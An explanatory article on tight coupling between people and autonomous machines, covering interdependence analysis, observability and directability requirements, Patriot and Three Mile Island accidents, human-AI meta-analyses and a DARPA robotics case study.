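# Tightly coupled human-machine interaction as a design requirement for autonomous systems

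## What tight coupling between a person and a machine means

A person and a machine are tightly coupled when the right action for each depends, moment to moment, on what the other is doing or about to do. Examples are a pilot flying beside an uncrewed aircraft and a programmer whose AI agent is changing the same program. Loosely coupled parties can work for a while without tracking each other, because their timing or division of roles leaves enough slack. The distinction matters for specifying and testing such machines, because a machine that performs well alone may fail when its partner's actions keep changing what it should do. Research on the subject comes from robotics, aviation, psychology and linguistics, and much of it is called human-autonomy teaming.

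Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, explain the difference with two machines. An advanced autopilot makes stability decisions that keep the pilot alive, yet the pilot treats it as part of the controls, setting a heading and an altitude and leaving the rest to it. They expect the same pilot to recoil from flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted human wingman. The pilot can easily check the autopilot's fixed function. Flying with the drone means giving up some control, so the pilot has to know whether it will help when needed and whether it understands the threats in the same way. The example isn't based on an experiment, but most pilots would probably recognise it.

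Lyons and colleagues argue that the need for human-autonomy teams arises where people and machines must interact in a tightly coupled way. But where a person can predict the machine's actions precisely, they add, the two may need no social relation at all. Their example is the stability augmentation in a control system, which responds continuously to the pilot's inputs and so is about as tightly coupled in time as a machine can be. Tight coupling alone therefore does not call for a teammate. Problems arise when the person cannot work out what the machine will do next and must rely on beliefs about its abilities and goals. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants saw why a path planner proposed re-routing an uncrewed aircraft. Compliance doubled, and an earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared.

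Most partnerships don't need exact prediction. In a game called Team Space Fortress, some programs learned to spin their spacecraft as they flew. The spin made no sense to anyone watching, but it did not get in the way of a human partner whose job was to shoot.

### Automation and autonomy

*Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the U.S. Air Force's Office of the Chief Scientist, uses "automation" for systems that perform only the specific actions they were designed to perform, with little or no operator involvement. It uses "autonomy" for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated. The report applies this distinction inconsistently, because it lists systems that recover an aircraft about to hit the ground as examples of automation but gives one such system, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, as its example of full autonomy.

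Others draw the line between automation and autonomy elsewhere or doubt that it exists. Lyons and colleagues regard machines as deterministic and algorithmic, so for them the difference lies in how people perceive the machine. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, treat autonomy as a higher level of automation, marked by self-determination. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, point out that the word "autonomy" can refer to the person's autonomy, the machine's, or the degree of autonomy in the relationship between them.

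For a specification, it is enough to define an autonomous system as a machine that chooses some of its own actions without a person commanding each one. Automation, by contrast, carries out a function its designers defined in advance, under conditions they also defined. Many machines do both, so the useful questions are which actions the machine chooses and whether the person working with it has to plan around them.

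### Coupling, joint activity and common ground

In *Distance Matters*, Olson and Olson (2000) studied people who work together from separate places. They call work tightly coupled when its parts depend heavily on one another and the work is nonroutine, even ambiguous, so that people need frequent, complex communication with short feedback loops. Loosely coupled work has fewer dependencies or is more routine. For example, an accounts office cannot pay a travel voucher until a manager approves it, but this strong dependency is still loosely coupled because the process is routine and nobody has to clarify anything.

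Their definition goes by how much communication the work requires. That is slightly too narrow for machines, since two parties carrying a table can adjust to each other through the table without exchanging a message. Whether each party's right action depends on the other's is the more general test. (Safety engineers use "tight coupling" in another sense, for processes with too little slack to contain a failure.)

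Coupling can also change while the job stays the same. Olson and Olson describe co-authors who plan an article together intensively, then draft their sections separately. They also found developers at a telecommunications company doing design work, which is usually tightly coupled, with only moderate or loose coupling, because everyone had learned the same process and knew who was responsible for what. Shared knowledge of this kind replaces some of the interaction.

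*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extends the linguist Herbert Clark's account of conversation and sets two criteria for joint activity: the parties intend to work together, and what each does depends on what the other does. Two musicians playing the same piece in different rooms are working in parallel rather than jointly, as are two researchers who each write half a paper and join the halves at the end.

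Mutual dependence applies easily to machines. Intention is harder to apply, since people disagree about whether a machine can intend anything. A designer can avoid much of this disagreement by focusing on what the intention is supposed to secure. Klein and colleagues describe a driver who agrees to lead another driver home. She slows down, avoids complicated shortcuts, and must signal before she abandons the convoy. An engineer can build the equivalent behaviour into a machine without settling whether the machine has intentions. Some tight coupling doesn't require a shared project at all. Drivers on a motorway have no common goal beyond their own safety, but they still have to adjust to one another.

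The convoy works only if both drivers know what they have agreed and each knows that the other knows it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this common ground, meaning the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people need before they can begin to coordinate. Common ground lets people communicate in few words. In a relay race, one word from the runner behind is enough to make the runner ahead reach back for the baton. Klein and colleagues stress that the parties must maintain common ground. It starts with what they bring to the task, grows with what they have both seen happen, and needs repair when their understandings diverge. An AI agent and a programmer who begin from the same written plan lose some of their common ground as soon as the programmer changes her mind and tells only a colleague.

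### Hard and soft interdependence

No pair can share everything that either party knows. In *Coactive Design*, a method for designing robots that work jointly with people, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue that the parties' interdependence determines which knowledge they need to share. Their definition of interdependence starts from capacity, meaning all the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources an entity needs to do an activity competently by itself. An entity that lacks some of these in a given context is dependent. For example, a robot that fetches drinks may know where the refrigerator is and how to open it, but lack the battery charge for the trip.

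Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that the parties rely on to manage their dependencies in a joint activity. Some dependencies are hard, meaning the activity cannot go ahead unless someone meets them. A freight car cannot move without an engine, and the engine needs the car to hold the cargo. Soft dependencies are optional opportunities to do the work better, such as when one party mentions that it is running late or warns the other to watch a step. Johnson and colleagues suggest, based on observation rather than measurement in their own work, that how teams handle soft dependencies often separates great teams from good ones. This gives designers a reason to look beyond the gaps that a machine must fill.

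Meeting one dependence tends to create another. A blind person can rely on a guide dog to see where to walk, but then has to control where the dog leads, a need that exists only while the person relies on the dog. Similarly, when an air force gives a pilot an uncrewed wingman to carry extra sensors, somebody has to direct the wingman and the pilot has to keep track of where it is. A requirement that lists only what the machine supplies will leave out the direction and monitoring it needs from people.

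Whether a dependency is hard or soft is separate from whether it is tight or loose. The travel voucher involves a hard dependency but leaves plenty of slack. A warning about a step is a soft dependency, yet it is useless if it comes a second late.

### Four cases, from loose to tight

A practical way to place a task on the scale is to ask how long one party can ignore the other before the work suffers. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, roughly how long it performs acceptably without human attention. Judging coupling also requires knowing how long the machine can ignore the person. The times for the four cases here are order-of-magnitude estimates, and most would be shorter in a busier or less orderly setting.

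A scheduled overnight job, such as a backup that starts at two in the morning, is loosely coupled to its owner. The owner can ignore it for perhaps eight hours, until somebody needs the result, and the job can run regardless of what the owner is doing. If it fails, it can usually just be run again.

Lyons and colleagues describe an automated warehouse cart that may be highly autonomous, choosing goals and planning where to put inventory, while using collision avoidance to keep clear of people. A human supervisor could probably leave the cart alone for ten minutes to an hour before a blocked aisle or misplaced pallet began to hold up other work. The cart cannot ignore a worker in its path for even a second, but the cart does nearly all the adjusting, rather than the worker. A machine can thus have a great deal of autonomy and still be loosely coupled to the people around it.

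When an AI coding agent and its user edit the same files at the same time, the slack shrinks to between a few seconds and a few minutes. Suppose the user renames a function while the agent is writing code that calls it by the old name. Someone will have to repair every further line that uses the old name, and neither party may notice the problem until the program fails to run. Gutwin and Greenberg's *Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness* discusses the human version of this problem. When people who share a workspace can see what the others are working on, they have less need for locks, which stop one person from changing an object while another is using it. Whether this holds for an agent depends on whether it receives the user's edits as they happen and changes its own work in response. A designer can also create slack by giving the agent a separate copy of the files. The two can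 then work independently for hours, but whoever merges the copies will have to resolve any conflicts.

When a person and a robot carry a heavy load together, they are tightly coupled, and neither can ignore the other for more than a few tenths of a second. If one stops and the other keeps walking, the load twists or falls. Lyons and colleagues treat a similar case, a human and an agent pushing a box, as an extreme of shared responsibility, and they consider the synchronisation very challenging. Yet they do not think a machine this closely coupled has to seem human. For example, they expect robots that keep exchanging workpieces with a person in a manufacturing cell to work without seeming human, although the robots and the person are highly interdependent. A machine wingman is a harder case because it is also highly interdependent with a person but has much more freedom to choose its own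 actions.

How tightly a person and a machine are coupled may also change during a task. A passenger might ignore a driverless car for half an hour and then have to take control from it. During this handover, the person and the car must track each other closely for several seconds. An average over the whole journey would make the task look loosely coupled.

### From Licklider to human-autonomy teams

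People wanted this kind of coupling well before they had machines that could support it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) foresaw a partnership with "very close coupling" between people and computers. To show how far the computers of his day fell short, he imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with one. The commander formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and waits until next week for a calculation that takes 47 seconds, by which time the battle is over. Licklider argued that thinking with a computer as one thinks with a colleague would require "much tighter coupling".

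Licklider considered symbiosis with the machine unnecessary when users can think a problem through in advance. Six decades later, Lyons and colleagues make a similar exception for machines whose actions a person can foresee. The main difference is the machine's role. In Licklider's partnership, people set the goals and judge the results, while the computer does the routine work and plays a secondary part in evaluation and diagnosis.

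By 2015 the Air Force's chief scientist was using the word "symbiotic" for an arrangement in which control of a function, or of a whole vehicle, would pass back and forth between airman and autonomous system, and a shared understanding of the situation would keep the transitions smooth. The office's reasons were that autonomous systems were unlikely to handle the full range of missions alone in the foreseeable future and that military operations would always need command and control. The U.S. National Academies have also applied Klein and colleagues' requirements for joint activity, among them common ground and the ability to redirect one another, to teams of people and machines. Johnson and colleagues' version for designers consists of observability, predictability and directability.

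The vocabulary has kept growing. Chen and colleagues, some of them at the U.S. Army's research laboratory, separately define human-machine symbiosis, human-machine teaming and human-autonomy teaming, the last of which requires interdependent work in distinct roles. Berretta and colleagues reviewed the literature on human-AI teaming and found no consistent definition. These labels convey that the parties depend on each other, but not how quickly each must respond. A contract for a "teammate" could describe a machine that its partner can leave alone for an hour or one that its partner cannot ignore for half a second, and an engineer would build the two very differently.

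## Deciding whether a task needs tight coupling

Before anyone specifies how quickly a machine and its partner must respond to each other, somebody should check that the task needs tight coupling at all. Coupling has real costs. The machine needs sensors and software to follow the person, the person has to spend attention on the machine, and neither can get far ahead of the other. Five questions, asked in this order, help to decide whether those costs are worth paying:

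1. Can the machine reliably do the whole task alone? If it can, and the law permits it, leave the task to the machine.
2. Can the person predict exactly what the machine will do? If so, an ordinary control or tool is enough.
3. Does each party hold something the other lacks, and does it keep changing during the work? If not, the better party can do the task alone, or the two can divide it in advance.
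4. Is there time to exchange it? If not, the person has to set limits beforehand and let the machine act within them.
5. What happens if the link between them fails? Without a safe fallback the design isn't ready, however well the pair performs while connected.

Only a task that gets through all five needs tight coupling.

### Applying the questions

How reliable a machine must be to work alone depends on how serious a failure would be and how many chances there are for one. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) examined this problem for weapons that would choose their own targets. One of his cases is the U.S. Army's Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the Patriot batteries had perhaps millions of opportunities to make this mistake and almost never did. But they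 fired in only 11 engagements, and two of those (18 per cent) brought down friendly aircraft. A supplier could truthfully quote either failure rate. Scharre adds that identical machines share their flaws, so thousands of copies of one program might make the same mistake in the same way, which is very unlikely with thousands of soldiers.

The law can also require a person to be involved in a task that the machine could do alone. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), U.S. defence policy requires designs that let commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The policy doesn't require them to control the weapon in real time, so a legal duty of this kind requires a person at some point in the process but not necessarily tight coupling.

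A machine's predictability has to be judged by what the operator knows, which may be less than what the designer knows. In the second Patriot shooting, a battery on standby falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but it was in automatic firing mode, in which "ready" amounted to an order to fire. Its missile killed the pilot of a U.S. Navy F/A-18. The rule for firing was fixed and simple, but the operator either didn't know which mode the battery was in or had forgotten what the mode implied.

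In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. Satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov had context that the system lacked, but he needed only one report from it to make his judgement. Continuous adjustment between a person and a machine becomes worthwhile when the knowledge of both keeps changing. For example, a programmer may revise what she wants each time she sees the program run, while her AI agent keeps finding out what the existing code allows.

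*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests similar questions for laboratories, including which party has shown more competence at each task and which has relevant information that the other can't get. It also recommends deciding when the two should form separate judgements before they communicate. This precaution is useful because an AI system may contribute little information that is independent of the person's.

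The time needed for an exchange includes the time needed to understand it. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, base an example on a December 2023 incident in which a busy air traffic controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. They imagine an AI system that recommends a new landing order. If the controller can't understand the recommendation in time, its benefit is lost. After this happens a few times, the controller may start to ignore the system or accept its advice without understanding it.

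A designer can add up the time it takes to notice a change, convey it, understand it and act on it, then compare the total with the time available to respond. A person and a robot carrying a table together can respond to each other in time by touch, but a person who had to read the same information on a screen would respond too late.

The link between the person and the machine may be a radio, a network or the person's attention. A warehouse cart that loses contact can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. If the machine must carry on alone, the designer has to ask again whether it can work reliably without the person, this time for a smaller job. Flying home and landing is much less demanding than continuing to select targets.

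### Full autonomy, supervision and separate jobs

A machine that works alone can react at its own speed, needs nobody to watch it and keeps working when an enemy jams the radio, but there may be nobody to stop it repeating a mistake. Scharre compares several weapons that attack radars and could, in principle, share the same seeker. A fault in that seeker would do very different amounts of harm in each. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may not be able to recall it. A reusable drone with several missiles could go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, unless a person had to approve each attack.

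Under supervision, a person sets the goals, watches for anything abnormal and intervenes when necessary. One person can often oversee several machines this way and still be able to stop them. But the person may approve a machine's mistake, as happened in the first Patriot shooting. The system mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft failed, and the operator gave the approval the system needed to fire. An Army investigation later criticised a culture of trusting the system without question. Supervision did not catch the first error in this case, but human crews did stop the Patriots from shooting down many more aircraft.

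Dividing the work into separate jobs requires less attention from everyone. Air traffic control is a good model. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, attribute its safety to deliberate separation. Controllers work in distinct sectors, follow strict rules when they pass an aircraft from one sector to the next, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. But when work is divided, neither party benefits from what the other learns until they combine their results. This delay matters little if the task is stable, but it can ruin a task whose goal changes partway through.

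### Coupling as a cause of accidents

Accident researchers treat tight coupling as a hazard. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow classified risky systems by whether their parts interact in complex ways that people can't foresee or readily see, and by how tightly those parts are coupled. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack to absorb it. He argued that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have accidents that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, and he called these accidents "normal" even if they are rare.

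The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure-release valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed. Several automatic safeguards had acted within 13 seconds, but the operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the open one.

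Critics have a strong case against coupling people to machines. If each party keeps adjusting to the other, a mistake by one becomes an input to the other. The displays, sensors and warnings that connect them add more parts that can fail. Perrow thought added safeguards could create new kinds of accident. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

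The stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows the harm that rapid mutual adjustment can do. According to U.S. regulators, an automated program completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and high-frequency trading programs reacted to it and to one another. The Dow Jones index lost almost 10 per cent within minutes. Others dispute what started the crash, but analyses generally agree that automated trading made it worse. On this view, a designer should put more slack between a person and a machine.

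The objection confuses mutual adjustment with tight coupling in Perrow's sense, where a process has little slack and failures spread quickly. Either can occur without the other. A pianist and a singer constantly adjust to each other, but a wrong note does no lasting damage. A chemical process can spread a failure within seconds with no person involved. A programmer and an AI agent editing the same files must also keep adjusting to each other, but they have plenty of slack if a version history lets them undo any change.

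Mutual adjustment can remove slack or help the pair recover, depending on whether it amplifies or dampens errors. Larwood and colleagues recommend tracing each possible failure through the exchanges between person and machine to see where it grows or fades. Suppose the landing system keeps revising its recommendation after tiny changes in its data. A controller who follows every revision will spread the instability to the pilots. If the system revises its advice only when the gain is large enough, the disturbance dies out.

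Coupling helps when one party can detect the other's error from separate evidence and correct it faster than it spreads. The Patriot crews could do this once they learned that a friendly aircraft had gone down. When both parties rely on the same faulty reading, or the correction comes too late, coupling just gives the error another way to spread. A designer who couples the parties tightly should therefore keep slack in the process around them, through spacing between vehicles, reversible actions or limits on how much a machine can do before it checks in. U.S. stock exchanges now have a similar safeguard, "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too quickly.

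Dulac and colleagues call Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, while engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen connections. Designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes another Patriot case, from 1991, when a battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The system was complex and tightly coupled, but specialists already understood the timing error responsible and had written a patch. They hadn't made the patch a priority because they doubted operators would run the computer for so long without a restart. A better understanding of how people used the system might have saved those soldiers.

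### Tools or teammates

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the idea of the machine as a partner. Shneiderman (2021), in *Human-Centered AI*, wants people to steer AI towards their own values and rejects design that puts the machine's autonomy first. He worries that a machine presented as a teammate will mislead and disappoint its users. He prefers the terms "supertools", "tele-bots" and "active appliances", which make it plain that the machine serves the person's goals. HCIL's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Maryland page about his framework, describes designs that combine high levels of automation with high levels of human control.

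The National Academies committee agreed that these arguments had merit but kept the word "team". It thought the criteria for a good teammate gave designers a goal, even though the AI systems of the time fell well short. It pointed out that soldiers have long worked with animals, and that calling a person and a machine a team doesn't make them equal in authority or responsibility. It also noted that the need for coordination grows as a machine becomes more capable.

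Calling a machine a teammate or a tool can change how people behave. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants either collaborated with a partner as a teammate or directed it as a tool. They sent more task-related messages in the teammate condition, whether the partner was a person or a machine, though more messages don't necessarily mean better results. The review also notes that only the person in such a team can come to harm or feel the loss, which supports Shneiderman's insistence on human control.

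The dispute matters less for a specification than it may seem, because neither word determines how tight the coupling must be. A surgeon's remotely operated instrument is clearly a tool, but it has to follow her hands from moment to moment. Shneiderman's argument is strongest where a person can predict exactly what the machine will do.

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied U.S. Department of Defense calls for research proposals issued between 2007 and 2023. They argue that the term "human-machine teaming" reassures the public that people will control AI in targeting, while the machine autonomy that teaming requires helps to legitimise further automation of weapons. They also cite critics who believe that faster automated targeting cannot be reconciled with international humanitarian law.

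Their evidence concerns what funders ask for, not how any fielded weapon performs. Still, only a detailed specification can address the complaint. According to the National Academies, a NATO working group concluded that meaningful control requires freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, an adequate understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. Evaluators can check each of these. An operator who has three seconds to approve a target but needs twenty to understand it does not have meaningful control, however the contract describes the arrangement.

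### Whether combining people and AI pays

Even with enough time and a safe fallback, a person and an AI working together may do worse than one of them alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most of today's AI systems existed. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper distinguishes "augmentation", where the pair beats the person alone, from "synergy", where it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

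Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The new collection covers 420 papers and hardly overlaps with the old one, yet the pattern is much the same:

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | g = 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) | g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
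| Pair against the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 allow the second comparison |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the stronger of the two did better still working alone. Excluding outlying experiments moves the 2026 figure for synergy closer to zero, to −0.20. Results varied greatly between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts how a particular human-AI pair will do.

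In the 2024 analysis, results differed clearly by type of task. Pairs showed a performance loss when they chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and an apparent gain when they created something open-ended, such as text or images (g = 0.19), although the gain could have been chance. *AutoAnalysis* found better results where the person and the AI divided the work. The earlier analysis had only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few to establish whether dividing the work helps. The newer finding is a correlation and may reflect other features of those experiments, but it favours trying separate jobs before tight coupling.

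There are reasons to doubt that the averages settle whether pairing helps. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind that analysis and found that the typical study gave people a single session, no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, pairs did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When people received both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but it rested on 24 effect sizes and the true effect could still have been zero. No study had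 varied feedback experimentally.

Feedback may help partly by teaching people to follow the AI when it is better. That would reduce the pair's losses, but a person who always follows the AI can only match its performance.

This evidence has a more basic limit when applied to tight coupling. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Giving advice in this way involves little of the continuous adjustment that flying in formation or carrying a load demands. The analysis also left out tasks that neither party can do alone, where the case for working together is strongest. Its results therefore apply best to a person who checks or uses an AI system's answers.

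### When the machine alone is better

The relative strength of the two parties mattered more than anything else in the 2024 analysis. Where people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows the contrast neatly, because it used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy for different tasks:

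| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent, someone who always knew which one to believe would score about 88 per cent on the reviews and 95 per cent on the birds. Combining their answers could therefore have improved accuracy on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

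A little arithmetic shows why this gets harder as machines improve. Take a task with two possible answers, where the AI is right a fraction *a* of the time. The person overrides a fraction *p* of its wrong answers and a fraction *q* of its right ones. The pair's accuracy is then

*a* + (1 − *a*)*p* − *aq*

and the pair beats the AI only if *p*/*q* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). With an AI that is right 73 per cent of the time, the person must be at least 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. At 95 per cent the ratio rises to 19, and at 99 per cent to 99. Few people could manage that without information the AI lacks.

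Scharre's report used chess to argue that the best systems would combine people and machines. In 2016 he noted that a person added nothing when players had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner probably adds little in slow games either.

However, chess and most of the experiments have fixed goals. At work, the goal often exists only in somebody's head. An AI agent may write better code than the programmer who uses it, but she knows what the program is for and may change her mind when she sees it run. She should stop checking every line and focus on what the agent can't find out for itself. How tightly the two need to be coupled depends on how often her intentions change and how much work the agent would waste before learning of the change.

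A machine can start to outperform its human partner during a contract, so a buyer should measure the person, the machine and the pair again whenever the model changes. Published averages will lag behind, because *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed experiments, many of them on models since replaced. If the new model does better alone than the pair does, and the person has nothing more to contribute, the buyer should loosen the coupling, even if the pair still does better than the person did alone.

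## Writing the requirement: who must see, predict and direct what

When a task needs tight coupling, the specification has to define it. A common wording is that the system must "keep a human in the loop". An engineer can't build from this, because it leaves open which decisions the person takes part in, what she can see, how long she has, what she can change, and what the machine does if she doesn't answer. A tester can't use it either, because almost any design with a person and an approval button would pass, including the Patriot system whose operator approved the shot at a British Tornado.

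In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It asked for a workable role that includes training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover. A specification for this role has to state what the human and the system need from each other, and set limits specific enough that a trial could show whether the pair meets them.

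### Observability, predictability and directability

Johnson and colleagues divide what the parties need from each other into three kinds. Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and view of the task. Predictability means each can foresee the other's next actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means each can change what the other does, by command, correction, suggestion or warning.

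All three apply in both directions, though it is easy to write only the half in which a person watches and commands a machine. A programmer and an AI agent who edit the same files might need the following:

| Property | What the programmer needs | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | To see which files the agent is changing and what goal it is working towards | To receive her edits as she makes them |
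| Predictability | To see the agent's next step before it starts | To have an agreed order of work that she keeps to |
| Directability | To stop the agent, correct it or undo its changes | To be able to warn her that an edit will break something, or ask her to decide |

In an earlier system by the roboticist Terrence Fong, help went only from the person to the robot. The robot could ask a person whether the things ahead were rocks, or whether it could drive through them. Johnson and colleagues extended his model so that the machine can also make up for gaps in what the person perceives, plans or does.

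They recommend providing only enough of each property to support the relationships that the pair relies on, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. EASA describes the same trade-off in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning in aviation. A detailed explanation helps a pilot understand what an AI system is doing but takes effort to absorb, while a very short one may confuse the pilot. The agency suggests concise explanations when time is short and fuller ones when the workload is low. Timing also matters. If an AI system can lower the undercarriage, the crew should know before it does so, because lowering the wheels changes how the aircraft performs.

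How much observability, predictability and directability a system needs depends on the task. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), a survey, listed how much is enough as an open research question, and nobody seems to have found a general formula since. The survey noted that directability ranges from occasional, coarse control to continuous, fine control. A warehouse supervisor may need only the first, while someone carrying a table with a robot needs the second.

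### Interdependence analysis step by step

Johnson and colleagues' procedure for working out these needs is called interdependence analysis. It can be carried out in seven steps:

1. Break the task into subtasks.
2. List the capacities that each subtask needs, including knowledge, skills, and the ability to sense, interpret, decide and act.
3. List the possible arrangements, with each party in turn doing the work and the others supporting it.
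4. Rate every party's capacity to do the work or to support it, using four colours.
5. Choose which of the possible relationships the design will support.
6. Derive the observability, predictability and directability requirements for each chosen relationship.
7. Build something that meets them, and go through the table again after every change to the design.

The colours mean different things for the party doing the work and the party supporting it:

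| Colour | Party doing the work | Party in support |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Must make up the shortfall |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

For example, a robot that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug gets yellow for recognition, and so does a person who can help it recognise the mug. A robot that can lift 50 pounds gets orange for a heavier load, and its helper gets orange because the lift can't happen without help. Orange support marks a hard dependency, while yellow and green support mark soft ones. Ordinary task analysis tends to miss soft dependencies because the work can go ahead without them.

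Fong's robot shows how a rating becomes a requirement. The robot could avoid obstacles but couldn't always reliably judge whether it could drive over or through one, and a person could help with that judgement. If the designer chooses to support this relationship, the person has to see the obstacle, which is an observability requirement. Her answer has to change what the robot does, which is a directability requirement. She also has to be able to count on the robot asking before it drives on, which is a predictability requirement. Fong met all three with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. Another designer could meet the same requirements with a headset or a map.

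The colours are coarse judgements. Yellow covers both a robot that succeeds 99% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time, although the second needs far more help. Adding a measured success rate beside each colour would make the table more useful. For tight coupling, the table also needs a column for time, because a person who needs ten seconds to give the right answer can't help with a decision due in two.

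### Picking up a hose

Johnson and colleagues tested the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas, with 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. The three tasks were walking over mud, hills and debris; connecting a hose to a spigot and opening a valve; and driving a vehicle along a road. Each task had five versions, and teams had 30 minutes for each attempt and didn't know the details in advance. DARPA limited bandwidth and imposed a network delay of at least 500 milliseconds to encourage autonomous solutions. The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), which included some of the method's inventors, chose to use more bandwidth so that the operator and robot could work together.

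Their analysis of how to pick up the hose led to different decisions for different parts of the job:

| Part of the job | Robot | Operator | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Could not | Could do it easily | Let the operator mark the hose |
| Stay balanced while stepping | Had to do it alone | Could contribute little because of the delay | Put a lot of work into the walking software |
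| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Let either do it, with help from the other |
| Check the grasp | Could not | Could, with a suitable view | Give the operator a view from any angle |

The robot had to balance by itself because the delay was too long for the operator to help. By a rough calculation, a freely toppling body with its centre of mass a metre above its feet leans nearly five times as far after half a second. The operator would then need more time to notice the problem and respond, and no display could make up for the delay.

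For recognition, the operator dragged a virtual hose into a three-dimensional model of the scene and lined it up with the sensor data. The software used the virtual hose's position to work out where the robot should stand and place its feet. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one on the screen. The operator could see the error and drag the virtual hose back, which also corrected the robot's information. The virtual hose therefore provided both observability and directability. The operator made 34 of these corrections over the five hose runs.

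The operator could predict the robot's movements because a virtual arm showed the position the real arm would take before it moved. The virtual arm was green if the robot could reach that position and red if it couldn't. The operator used it for 99 per cent of arm commands. But three of the five runs would have failed if the team had removed the older, rarely used controls for moving each joint separately.

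The robot's hand hid the hose from its own camera, so operators needed another view to check the grasp. They could look at the model from any angle, and changed the angle about 34 times per run. They gave 87 per cent of their commands through this movable view, which made it the main display rather than the live video.

The team's attempt to automate the grasp shows why the seventh step matters. They recorded a successful grasp and lift as a script and had the robot replay it, but the script failed repeatedly. The robot couldn't check its own grasp, and replaying the whole sequence left the operator no chance to check it either.

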